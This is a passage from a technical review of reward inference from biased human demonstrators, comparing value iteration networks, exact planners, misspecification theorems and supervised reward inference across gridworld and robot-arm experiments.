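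The two measures give different results because prediction passes the inferred reward through the planner learned alongside it, while percent reward passes it through an optimal planner. Training without the optimal start only requires the reward and the learned planner to fit each other, so a reward map can fit its own planner perfectly and still be useless with any other planner.

Suppose training produces a map in which every reward is one cell too far to the left. The VIN's first layer is a convolution, so it can shift the whole map one cell to the right using a kernel with a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The later layers then receive the correct map and predict the demonstrator perfectly. The predictions stay correct when the walls change, because the walls are a separate input channel that is not shifted. But a machine that plans optimally with the inferred map walks to the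 empty cell beside the best square and stays there, earning almost nothing.

The penalty on large weights doesn't help, since a kernel that shifts the map has the same weights as one that leaves it unchanged, but in different positions. A single 3×3 kernel can shift the map in eight directions, and several layers together can scramble it in far more complicated ways. There are many more ways to shift or scramble the map than to flip signs, and planning with a scrambled map usually leads to a square with no reward. This would account for runs that score near zero instead of far below it.

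Shah and colleagues do not explain why the random start predicts better than the optimal one. Perhaps the optimal start keeps the network close to a planner that treats the inferred values as actual rewards. Each inferred map has a separate number for every cell, with no penalty on any of them. A network with a random start can learn a different use for these numbers, storing details of how the demonstrator moves, many of which remain true after the walls change.

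Even among the methods that start sensibly, small differences in accuracy are a poor guide to how much of the reward a method recovers. For the noisy naive demonstrator, the joint procedure predicts 60.5 percent of moves and recovers 75.8 percent of the reward, while the known-rewards procedure predicts 60.4 percent and recovers 98.5 percent. When an observer wrongly assumes that the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is optimal, accuracy is only about 4 points lower than with the joint procedure, but percent reward is 83 points lower. The exact planner predicts just 25.7 percent of the optimal demonstrator's moves but recovers 98.1 percent of the reward.

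Christiano's easy goal inference problem implied that a perfect predictor might not reveal what a person wants. In these simulations, ordinary training found such predictors, and Shah and colleagues could tell that the inferred rewards were worthless only because they had written the true ones. With a real person, an observer who knows the rewards in some tasks could set a few of those tasks aside, infer their rewards as if they were unknown, and compare the results with the known rewards. The joint procedure is meant for cases where no rewards are known, so its users couldn't run this check and would have to trust the starting point.

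## Exact but wrong planners against learned but approximate ones

All four methods in the 2019 comparison used the same value iteration network, so the comparison shows how much learning helps reward inference but not how much the network's errors hurt it. To measure that harm, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with a hand-written planner and inferred rewards by backpropagating through it. They concluded that the network's errors hurt far more than learning helps. Their full results support this for demonstrators who make no random errors, but suggest the opposite for those who do.

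### Soft value iteration

Ordinary value iteration ends by picking the best action, and a small change in a reward usually leaves that choice as it was, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. Soft value iteration replaces each maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

If two actions are worth 10 and 4, log-sum-exp gives 10.002, almost the maximum. If both are worth 10, it gives 10.69. Its derivative with respect to each action's value equals the probability that a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would choose that action. When two actions are worth 10 and 9, the better one gets 73 percent of the gradient and the other gets 27 percent, so the search also adjusts rewards that matter only to the second-best plan.

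The surplus over the true maximum can distort the plan. Five equally good actions add log 5, about 1.6, at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95, this adds up to 32 over an unlimited future, while standing forever on a square worth 1 earns 20. A soft planner can therefore prefer places with many equally good moves to a modest reward. The observer can make this effect negligible by inferring larger rewards, and choices from a perfectly reliable demonstrator favor larger rewards anyway. But large rewards fit a noisy demonstrator poorly, because they predict more reliable choices than the demonstrator makes.

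With the exact planner, Shah and colleagues recovered 98.1 percent of the available reward from the optimal demonstrator. They compare this with 86.9 percent for the known-rewards procedure and 86.2 percent for the joint procedure. The 86.2 seems to be a mistake, because their full table lists it for the variant that alternates between training the planner and training the rewards, and lists 88.5 for the joint procedure. The network therefore recovered about 10 to 11 percentage points less than the exact planner. Its results also varied more, with error margins of 1 to 3 points in most rows, against 0.1 or 0.2 for the exact planner.

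### What the full table shows

Shah and colleagues write that this loss of 11 points "dwarfed" the benefit of learning, but it is much larger than the benefit only if the observer already knows whether the assumption of optimality or the Boltzmann assumption better suits each demonstrator. In that case, the known-rewards procedure leads by 3.8 points. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, it beat the assumption of optimality by 22.5 points and the Boltzmann assumption by 9.8.

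The loss also comes from a single demonstrator, the optimal one, who has no bias for the network to learn. The appendix gives the exact planner's score for the other eleven. The averages below for demonstrators with and without noise do not appear in the paper and come from adding up its rows:

| Demonstrators | Exact planner, assumed optimal | Network, assumed optimal | Network, assumed Boltzmann | Known-rewards procedure | Joint procedure |
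|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 95.8 | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Six with noise | 48.1 | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 |
| All twelve | 71.9 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Without noise, the exact planner scored 9 points higher on average than the known-rewards procedure, although it was the wrong model for five of the six demonstrators. It scored higher for every demonstrator, by about 5 points for the two hyperbolic discounters and by 15 for the overconfident one. Assuming the wrong bias hardly lowered its scores for the naive, sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident demonstrators, which were between 96.1 and 98.9. Only for the short-sighted demonstrator was its score noticeably lower, at 87.5.

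With noisy demonstrators, the same planner scored 44 points below the known-rewards procedure. It recovered 8.7 percent of the reward from the Boltzmann-rational and noisy overconfident demonstrators, about 48 percent from the two noisy discounters, 83.4 percent from the noisy myopic one and 92.1 percent from the noisy underconfident one. The network that assumed optimality averaged only 0.7 points less, so exact calculation did almost nothing to make up for that wrong assumption.

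Shah and colleagues' conclusion holds when the assumed planner is only mildly wrong, and it fails when the planner leaves out noise altogether. The noisy half of the table is surely more relevant to work with real people. But hardly anyone who studies real people assumes that they never make random errors, so the exact optimal planner is also a weak baseline. The obvious alternative is an exact Boltzmann-rational planner, but Shah and colleagues report no results for one, or for an exact planner with the correct bias.

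Without noise, replacing the network with exact calculation while keeping the assumption of optimality added about 9 points. If the same change added as much to the network that assumed a Boltzmann-rational planner, the average for the noisy demonstrators would rise from 84.8 to about 94, slightly above the known-rewards procedure. This is a rough guess, and the gain could be much smaller, as it was for the noisy demonstrators under the assumption of optimality. The known-rewards procedure also recovered more than 98 percent of the reward from the two noisy discounters, so the network's errors do not always lower the score by 10 points. Their effect seems to depend on how much can be inferred from the behaviour.

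### Exact planners with the right bias

Chan and colleagues supply part of what the table lacks. They note that Shah and colleagues found only a limited benefit from modelling bias and attributed this to the brittleness of the network. They present their own comparison with perfect models as a measure of how much modelling bias could help. Their observer computes the exact probability of every candidate reward function, given the demonstrator's moves and a stated model of the bias, without using a network or gradient descent.

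Chan and colleagues ran this experiment in 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions, where every action led to one of two states by chance. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 moves. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally gave the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who learns nothing leaves each candidate at 1 in 64 and scores 4.16.

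Given 30 moves and the correct model of each demonstrator, the observer learned most from demonstrators who were moderately optimistic about chance events, followed by those who greatly underestimated their control over events, and then by Boltzmann-rational ones with β = 10. Treating every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational harmed the observer's learning by much more than the difference between any two biases.

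A smaller mistake about the type of bias did less harm. An observer who confused a fixed horizon with a lowered discount factor still did significantly better than one who assumed noise.

These results seem to conflict with the 2019 table, where ignoring a bias usually lowered the exact planner's score by a point or two. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Unlike percent reward, log loss penalises an observer for giving the true rewards a low probability, even if the rewards it gives a higher probability would lead to the same plan.

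The driving simulation of Chan and colleagues shows how far apart the two kinds of score can be. The simulated driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead while merging into traffic, and had one of four possible reward functions:

| Driver's horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true rewards | Return from planning with inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
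| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four candidates, an observer who learns nothing has a log loss of 1.386, so the driver with the longest horizon revealed essentially nothing. The last two columns come from a separate method that estimates a single reward function. For that driver, the estimate matched the true rewards poorly (1 would be a perfect match), yet a car that planned with it still earned 86 percent of the normalised return. That error could be acceptable if the car only has to merge safely here, but it would matter much more if the same rewards had to guide the car on a different road.

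Chan and colleagues gave their observer the correct type of bias, which nobody can do for a real person. Their results don't show whether a network could learn an accurate enough model of the planner.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

Any learned planner will be slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the planner can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that they can, but also that the reward errors stay small under an extra condition.

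The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any recorded data, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and is likely to produce those data, but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ near 0 means that they like small numbers, and θ near 1 means that they like large ones. The person is noisily rational, except that if θ is close to 0, they greatly overrate a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that this barely changes their overall behaviour. But if someone with θ near 0 picks 1, an observer will conclude that θ is close to 1, which is the largest possible error.

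Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the actions the observer happened to record. A real person who overrated 1 would presumably overrate 0.99 too.

The encouraging theorem assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises cannot become attractive again as the reward rises further. Then

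expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the situations the person encounters and the actions they take, of the logarithm of each action's probability under the person's policy divided by its probability under the model. Under this condition, every improvement in the model tightens the bound on the error.

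Planning can easily break the condition, as Hong and colleagues show with a grid of nine cells. Going up from the centre is worth whichever is larger, θ or 10 − θ. If another direction were worth 6, going up would be the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The problem arises because the planner chooses between two destinations, which planners do all the time.

Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be very weak. For a demonstrator whose discount factor differs from the model's, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most

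2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the discount factors of the model and the person. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to about 670. A divergence that large would mean that the person's typical action was e⁶⁷⁰ times less likely under the model. The bound does grow only in proportion to the bias, but for far-sighted planners it starts from an enormous multiple.

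Their experiments are more reassuring. In three 8×4 gridworlds, the demonstrator could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to a goal of unknown value. Moves went astray 30 percent of the time. As the demonstrator became more short-sighted, or underestimated the risk of going astray, the error in the inferred value grew no faster than the divergence.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then gave the observer a series of player models ranging from a near-optimal one to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the observer inferred where the players were trying to land.

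This is rare evidence from real people, though from an easy case. The observer had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, whereas the grids of Shah and colleagues required one for every cell. The players' biases were also fully known, since the imitation stood in for the players.

### Worst cases

Skalse and Abate ask which wrong models of a demonstrator still guarantee a correct reward function, given unlimited data. In their first paper on this, they count an inferred reward function as correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order. Assuming optimality doesn't guarantee even the weaker result for any demonstrator who departs from that assumption. The Boltzmann-rational model does better, but it guarantees the correct ranking only if its sole error is the value of β.

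*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states a similar result for causal entropy maximisation, the model in which people plan by soft value iteration and expect their own later choices to be random. This model is robust to a wrong estimate of how random people are, but to no other mistake. That guarantee doesn't cover the noisy demonstrators of Shah and colleagues, because those demonstrators ignore their own noise when they plan.

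These standards are strict, since a single misplaced policy counts as failure. In practice, the exact optimal planner recovered at least 96 percent of the reward from four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, although the theory did not guarantee this. Skalse and Abate recognised the problem and presumed that if the model's discount factor and transition probabilities were nearly right, the inferred rewards would be too.

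*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that slightly wrong assumptions about the planner can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, there are reward functions for which the error reaches about 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of the transition probabilities.

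For example, suppose a person receives a reward of 900 for entering a cell and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth 900 at the time of entry, so the two cancel and the person has no reason to visit or avoid the cell. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 therefore cannot tell whether the reward and penalty are part of the person's reward function. With a factor of 0.91, the penalty is worth 910 at entry, so each visit has a net value of −10. If the person's other rewards are around 1, this outweighs them.

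Few people have preferences like that, and such preferences cannot arise in the grids of Shah and colleagues, where the reward depends only on the cell and not on how the demonstrator enters or leaves it. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards to get around their results, but warn that the true reward function must then be among those the observer allows. Inference can still go wrong under such a restriction: in the corridor, where rewards also depend only on the cell, the wrong horizon was enough to make the two ends look almost equally good.

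Their remaining result concerns small errors in the observed policy itself, and it applies to every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards. Someone who slightly prefers A might choose it 50.1 percent of the time, while someone who slightly prefers B might choose A 49.9 percent of the time. These policies are almost identical but come from opposite preferences, so a tiny error in the model or the data can reverse the inferred preference. This does little harm if the person is almost indifferent, but a lot if they care strongly and choose very unreliably.

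Skalse and Abate also criticize the more optimistic theorem. They call the concavity condition opaque and point out that the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards can be tiny even when the preferences are opposite, as with a very small reward and its negative. Both objections seem fair. But their own theorems describe the worst possible reward function and do not estimate how often an observer would encounter one.

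### Deeper planning networks

Shah and colleagues expected their procedures to improve as differentiable planners improved. Planning networks have since become far better at solving mazes, mainly because researchers learned to train much deeper networks.

Repeating the 2016 network's loop more often doesn't work by itself. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the network on 15×15 mazes. On tasks with shortest paths of up to 30 steps, it solved 99.8 percent with 20 layers and fewer than 1 percent with 100. The gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through so many layers. Their Highway VIN adds connections that skip groups of layers. During training, it also uses random actions in the planning loop, and a filter discards any resulting value lower than the one the network already had.

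A Highway VIN with 200 layers solved 98 percent of the tasks that needed 60 to 100 steps, while the original VIN solved no more than 76 percent at any reported depth. On 25×25 mazes with paths of 130 to 230 steps, a Highway VIN with 300 layers solved 90 percent and the original at most 8 percent.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, went further with a network they call DT-VIN, for "dynamic transition". It differs from the original in three ways:

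- It computes a separate kernel for every cell from the map around that cell, so a move into a wall can have different consequences from a move into an open cell.
- It forces the weights in the kernels to behave like probabilities. Without this step, the gradients exploded and the network failed every task.
- During training, it corrects the output of intermediate layers as well as the last one, starting from the layer whose number equals the length of the shortest path.

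On 100×100 mazes, the DT-VIN solved 89 percent of tasks with shortest paths of 1,200 to 1,800 steps. The original VIN and the Highway VIN solved no tasks with shortest paths over 600 steps.

Greater depth alone would probably not have helped the 2019 experiment much. Its grids were 14×14, and the original network with 20 layers already handles short paths on mazes of about that size. Shah and colleagues used only 10 repetitions, so some extra depth might have helped, but they would not have needed anywhere near 5,000 layers. The separate kernels look more useful, because with them the network no longer needs penalties to represent walls. The network could also learn that someone is overconfident on ice and accurate on dry ground, if the map marks the ice.

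Kernels that behave like probabilities would make overconfidence easier to read from the weights, but they could make impatience harder to represent. If the weights for each action add up to 1, the kernel cannot shrink future values, so the network has to represent impatience in some other way, such as a penalty for each step. Hyperbolic discounting would also remain a problem, because the network still applies the same kernels in every iteration.

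The training method also assumes that the demonstrator plans well. It needs the length of the shortest path to the goal, but a demonstrator with seven rewards to choose from has no single goal, and a biased one may not take a shortest path to any reward. Researchers would have to replace this length with an estimate of how far ahead the demonstrator looks, which is one of the things they are trying to learn.

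A more flexible planner could also make it easier to explain behaviour with the wrong rewards, as the randomly initialised network did in 2019. This risk seems modest for the DT-VIN because, with four actions and 3×3 kernels, the part that computes the kernels has only 324 weights. That is more than the original VIN's 36, but still far too few to memorise a person's moves on thousands of grids.

Both 2024 papers trained their networks to imitate shortest paths and measured how often the networks reached the goal. Neither used biased demonstrators or inferred rewards, so we can't tell from their success rates how much of the 9-point gap to the exact planner a newer network would close. If it closed the whole gap, the known-rewards procedure would score about 96 on the demonstrators without noise, the same as the exact planner, and would keep its large lead on the noisy ones. The procedure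 would still have to beat an exact planner that allows for noise.

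## How much data is needed, and inferring rewards without a planner

The 2019 experiments used a lot of data to learn a planner. Shah and colleagues fixed the number of demonstrations at 8,000, each a complete policy. The known-rewards procedure trained its planner on 7,000 of these policies and their rewards, then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. The joint procedure used all 8,000 policies without their rewards, plus another 7,000 from a simulated optimal agent.

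The simulated policies took only computing time to generate, but getting the other 8,000 from a real person would take a lot of work. Each map had 196 cells, at least half of them open, so a complete policy contains between 98 and 196 choices. The 7,000 policies with known rewards contain between 0.7 and 1.4 million choices. At one choice per second, a person would need 190 to 380 hours to make them all.

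Noise greatly increases the amount of data needed, because the procedures received exact action probabilities, which an observer of a real person would have to estimate. If the person takes an action about half the time, estimating its probability with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 visits to the same cell. A hundred visits to every cell would bring the total to between 70 and 140 million choices.

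The experiments used only complete policies. Recorded trips would be much easier to collect, but a trip of ten moves shows the policy in at most ten cells.

The number of policies never changed, so the results can't show whether 800 would have been enough. That count may also be a misleading measure, because an observer learns about a bias only where the biased person and an unbiased one would act differently. In the seven-cell corridor, the short-sighted person and an optimal planner choose different moves in three cells. In the four-cell corridor they agree everywhere, so even a million records of it would reveal nothing about the bias. If a bias changed the demonstrator's move in 2 percent of cells, 7,000 maps with 100 open cells each would contain 14,000 informative moves. Seventy such maps would contain 140, which might be plenty for a bias as regular as overconfidence.

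### What the planning loop saves

The nearest thing to a learning curve comes from the original value iteration network. Tamar and colleagues trained it on different shares of their 16×16 data, both in its usual form and with separate weights for each repetition of the planning loop. On new maps, the two versions reached the goal this often:

| Share of the training data | Same weights in every repetition | Separate weights |
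|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

With shared weights, losing four fifths of the data cost about one percentage point. With separate weights it cost almost four.

A fifth of the data is 7,000 paths, which a person could walk in a few weeks. But an optimal planner generated these paths, so a network that missed someone's overconfidence entirely could score just as well. The experiment shows that a VIN can learn to plan well from a modest amount of data, but learning how a particular person departs from good planning is probably harder.

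An observer could also start with a network that already plans well, as the 2019 joint procedure did, and use the person's data only to learn their errors. Tamar and colleagues took a similar approach on a harder task, in which the network had to push a particle around obstacles with continuous forces. They had only 200 training maps, so they set the planning kernels to ordinary grid moves before training. The network's average final distance from the goal was 0.30 on the training maps and 0.35 on new ones, compared with 0.39 and 0.59 for a convolutional network without a planning loop.

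### Where known rewards could come from

The known-rewards procedure also needs 7,000 reward maps, each with a number for every cell. Shah told Filan that this setting is "unrealistic in practice" and mainly helps with intuition.

The simplest way to get behaviour with known rewards is to ask someone to steer to a marked square and assume that the square is their goal. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that a computer can then label as many states with rewards as the researcher likes, so only the behaviour is scarce. They cite earlier work that used such tasks to estimate how noisy people are or what they believe about the effects of their actions. But an instruction to reach one square doesn't create a trade-off, so someone who is short-sighted when choosing between a small reward nearby and a large one far away may still reach the square without trouble.

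Payment can create trade-offs, and Filan's lottery tickets would make the reward values exact, at least for people who judge probabilities correctly. But Filan added that the experimenter has a limited number of tickets and that the person eventually wins. The limited supply is a serious problem at the scale of the 2019 experiments. In the corridor, twenty steps can earn up to 170 tickets if the ends give 1 and 10. Over 7,000 such tasks, that is up to 1.2 million tickets. If they all go into a single draw for $10,000, each is worth less than a cent, and few people would plan carefully for so little.

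People also want things that the experimenter doesn't reward. Suppose someone can earn one ticket at a nearby square or two tickets at a square ten steps further on, and stops at the nearby one. They may have seen the second square and decided that one more ticket wasn't worth ten more key presses, but a planner trained on this behaviour would learn to model the person as short-sighted. In later tasks, the observer would then correct for a bias that the person doesn't have.

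Schwarzer and colleagues suggest a third source of data on wants that nobody can set by instruction. Researchers would watch people in everyday life and ask them, or other people, to label the goals, rewards or preferences, and might also estimate the rewards from speech or facial expressions. These labels bring back the original problem in a milder form, because interpreting them requires a model of how people's wants affect what they say and how they look. A smoker who tells a researcher they want to quit may mean it, or may be giving the answer they think the researcher hopes for.

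Some methods need much less information than a reward for each cell. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work that learns from attempts ranked by quality or labeled as failures. An observer can often tell which of two drives was better without knowing the reward for either. The 2019 procedures can't use these labels directly because the planner takes a complete reward map as input.

Collecting the data could change the person, because someone who plans routes through 7,000 maps will get better at planning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that people are often still learning to act well while an observer collects data. In its model, a learner chooses actions and receives rewards. A predictor sees only the actions and revises its estimate of the reward function after each one.

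Such learning breaks the assumption that one planner fits all the tasks. An observer who measured a bias in early tasks with known rewards would overcorrect for it after practice had reduced it. Mixing the known tasks among the unknown ones would reduce this error, but the observer would then learn an average of the person's early and late planning.

### From behaviour straight to reward

An observer with pairs of behaviour and reward can use them to train a network that infers rewards directly, instead of training a planner. In Supervised Reward Inference, which Schwarzer and colleagues first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, the network takes behaviour as input and outputs a reward function, so the observer doesn't have to freeze a planner and then search for rewards.

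The choice between A and B shows the difference. Let d again be how much more the person wants A than B. With a bias of 1, they choose A this often:

| Preference for A (d) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that go to A | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

An observer with enough known tasks can draw a curve through these points and use it to infer d from how often the person chooses A, without representing the bias as a separate quantity. If the person chooses A half the time in a new task, the curve correctly gives d = −1.

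The known-rewards procedure got the same answer from a single known task, because its formula already specified how preference and bias combine. The curve needs known tasks with many different values of d, but the observer doesn't need the right formula. The curve would work even if a person responded to their own preferences in a way that no planning network can imitate, as long as different preferences led to different behaviour.

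For tasks with many states, Schwarzer and colleagues use two networks, f and g, and train them to minimise

E[ ( g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − r(s) )² ]

Here τ₁ to τ_N are N records of the person's behaviour in one task, such as N trips. The encoder f compresses them into a list of numbers that describes the task. The network g takes this list and a state s, and predicts the reward r(s). Training repeats four steps:

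1. Pick a batch of tasks, and N records of behaviour from each.
2. Encode the records of each task.
3. Predict the rewards of states whose rewards are known.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the squared error.

The labelled states can include ones the person never visited. Ideally, they cover every state a machine might reach when it later acts on the inferred rewards.

Schwarzer and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of what someone wants, not necessarily as an attempt to get it. Pointing at a cup doesn't move it, but it is a useful clue about where the cup should go. A planner that produced pointing from a reward for moving the cup would be very odd, but a network can learn to map pointing to rewards from examples alone.

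### What the optimality theorem guarantees

When behaviour fits several reward functions, the network minimises squared error by predicting their average, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose that in the training corridors the left end always has a reward of 1, and the right end has a reward of 0 or 10 equally often. The short-sighted person walks left from cell 2 in both cases, so nobody can tell from this walk which reward is at the right end, and the trained network predicts the average, 5.

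The best reward to plan with for the right end is its average, 5, even though the actual reward is never 5. Over twenty steps, going right gives an average total of 17 × 5 = 85, compared with 19 for going left. A machine that goes right will get no reward half the time, but no other plan has a higher average. Planning with the average reward function maximises the average total because a plan's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way. Schwarzer and colleagues prove this in general by extending an older result for finite tasks.

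Their main theorem states that, as the number of training tasks grows without limit, the inferred rewards converge to this average in every state at once. The expected return from planning with them then approaches the best that anyone could achieve given the behaviour. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The sets of states, observations and actions are compact (roughly, bounded and including their edges), and total rewards are bounded.
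- The possible weights also form a compact set, and the network's output can't change arbitrarily fast as the state or the behaviour changes, whatever weights it has.
- Some setting of the weights gives exactly the right average.
- Training finds the lowest possible error on the training data.
- The behaviour and rewards in training follow the same distribution as those the observer meets later, and the labelled states cover every state that anyone can reach.

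Only the number of tasks has to grow. The number of labelled states per task can stay fixed.

The proof also bounds the loss from imperfect training. If the inferred reward is off by at most δ in every state, planning with it loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With the gridworlds' discount factor of 0.95, this is 40δ. Walking to a square worth 1 eight steps away earned 13.3, so an error of 0.01 in each cell could reduce that by at most 3 percent, and an error of 0.1 by up to 30 percent.

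This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, which concerns inference from behaviour alone, because here the known rewards supply the missing information. An observer with a perfect model of the person's planning and the right prior over rewards could reach the same average using Bayes' rule, so the theorem doesn't favour the direct route over a planner. It guarantees that the observer loses nothing by skipping the planner if the number of tasks is unlimited. Experiments are needed to determine how many tasks are enough in practice.

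### Back to the gridworlds

Schwarzer and colleagues reran the 2019 benchmark and added their own method to the comparison. They kept the budget of 8,000 tasks but split it into 5,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for inference, and ran everything 30 times. The 5,000 training tasks contained between 500,000 and 1 million open cells, each with its true reward and the demonstrator's action probabilities.

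Since this benchmark supplies complete policies, they replaced the encoder for trips with a U-Net, a standard image network that shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it. Its input for each cell was the five action probabilities, the coordinates and whether there was a wall. It produced the whole reward map in one pass.

The direct method matched or beat the known-rewards procedure for every demonstrator. Schwarzer and colleagues describe its performance as near the ceiling. They show the scores only in a bar chart, so the exact margins are hard to state. The known-rewards procedure's original scores left the most room for improvement on the overconfident and short-sighted demonstrators.

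This result helps explain the disappointing scores of 2019. The policies evidently contained enough information to recover nearly all of the reward, even for demonstrators where the learned planner recovered only about 80 percent. The missing 20 percent was therefore due mostly to the method rather than the bias.

However, the direct method had an advantage that has little to do with planning. Every map had exactly seven squares with a reward or penalty. A network that outputs reward maps can learn this from 5,000 examples and set almost all the remaining squares to zero. The known-rewards procedure had just as many true reward maps for training, but it used them only to fit the planner, and its search for new rewards did not penalise unlikely maps. A fairer test of the two directions would give the planner a prior over reward maps too, for example by penalising maps with many nonzero squares.

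Inferring rewards from a gridworld policy may also be easier than planning. The policy gives a high probability of staying put on a good square, and the moves in the surrounding cells lead towards it. The short-sighted person in the corridor stays at both ends, but the point where their moves switch from left to right hints at which end has the larger reward. An image network can detect such patterns without computing long-term values, which the 2019 network often couldn't propagate far enough across the map.

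### How many tasks a robot arm needed

Schwarzer and colleagues varied the amount of data in their robotics experiments. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a goal, and in another it had to pick up an object and carry it there. In the demonstrations, the hand instead moved in a circle around the goal's mirror image, on the opposite side of a fixed point. The network was given ten such demonstrations per task and was used to infer the reward. A second arm then learned to act on the inferred reward by trial and error.

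The score is 1 minus the remaining distance to the goal, as a fraction of the starting distance, averaged over the whole attempt. Even a perfect arm scores below 1 because it needs time to get there. With the true rewards, arms scored 0.957 for reaching and 0.903 for picking and placing. With inferred rewards, they scored as follows:

| Training tasks | Reach: 100 labels per task | Reach: 1,000 | Reach: 10,000 | Pick and place: 100 | Pick and place: 1,000 | Pick and place: 10,000 |
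|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.495 | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.502 |
| 320 | 0.780 | 0.866 | 0.893 | 0.221 | 0.768 | 0.708 |
| 1,280 | 0.860 | 0.916 | 0.930 | 0.614 | 0.715 | 0.784 |

Three standard imitation methods all assume the demonstrator is doing the task properly. In the reaching task, they ended up further from the goal than they started, and they made no progress in the other task.

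Adding tasks helped more than adding labels. For reaching, 128,000 labels spread over 1,280 tasks gave 0.860, while 800,000 labels concentrated in 80 tasks gave 0.812. This is inconvenient for studies with people, because a computer can often add labels automatically, but each new task needs new behaviour from people.

For picking and placing, training on 320 tasks with 1,000 labels each worked better than training on the same tasks with 10,000 labels each. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their network and report that larger networks improved steadily with more data. The difference could also be due to chance, since the standard errors were 0.05 to 0.06.

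If each demonstration took half a minute, a person could give ten demonstrations for each of 80 tasks, or 800 in total, in under seven hours. The 12,800 demonstrations for 1,280 tasks would take about 107 hours. This is far less than the gridworld data would require, but there was less to learn about each arm task. The arm's goal was a single point described by three numbers, while a gridworld can have a different reward in every cell.

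Schwarzer and colleagues also trained a version that predicted just those three numbers. With 80 tasks, it scored 0.927 on reaching and 0.764 on picking and placing. A hand-written controller then moved the arm to the predicted point. Using this controller accounts for part of the improvement, because a small error in the predicted point leaves the arm only slightly off target, whereas an arm that learns by trial and error can exploit any mistake in an inferred reward function.

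If the labelled states left out some region, the network could give it far too high a reward, and the arm would learn to go there. This happened often enough to be the main practical difficulty. In the picking task, the true reward included a large bonus for success and small rewards for approaching and grasping the object. Getting the bonus right reduced the network's error most, so it fit the small rewards poorly, and some arms never learned to grasp. To correct this, Schwarzer and colleagues had to gradually raise the share of states from the picking task during training.

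The method worked well with demonstrations that a planning network could not learn from. In one experiment, the hand reached towards the place where the object should go, without touching the object. After training on 1,280 tasks, the method inferred rewards from 100 such gestures per task. Those rewards led to a score of 0.822, while the three imitation methods scored about zero. The method also worked with a single noisy demonstration of a new task, though less accurately than with many. All the demonstrators were simulated, and their strange habits were the same in every task.

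### When the ground, the map or the task changes

Everything the direct method learns depends on the training distribution, which includes the person's habits, the range of things they want and the world they act in. Unlike the joint procedure, it cannot be trained without known rewards. Even with many known rewards, it may make errors when new tasks differ from the training tasks.

Suppose the known tasks in the choice between A and B only had preferences from −1 to 1, so the person never chose A more than 88 percent of the time. In a new task, they choose it 95 percent of the time. The planner's formula gives d + 1 = 2.94, so d = 1.94. A network has only learned the curve up to 88 percent, so its estimate of d could be almost anything. The planner can extrapolate here because its formula is right, but a wrong formula would give an equally precise estimate.

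A change in the world can alter what the same behaviour reveals about a person's rewards. For example, suppose a path of five cells runs along the edge of a pit. On wet ground, each step has a 10 percent chance of a slip into the pit, so if falling in carries a penalty of p, the average penalty for taking the path is about 0.5p. A detour has a penalty of 1, so the person takes the detour if p is above 2 and the edge if p is below 2. A network trained on wet ground learns that people who walk along the edge don't much mind the pit.

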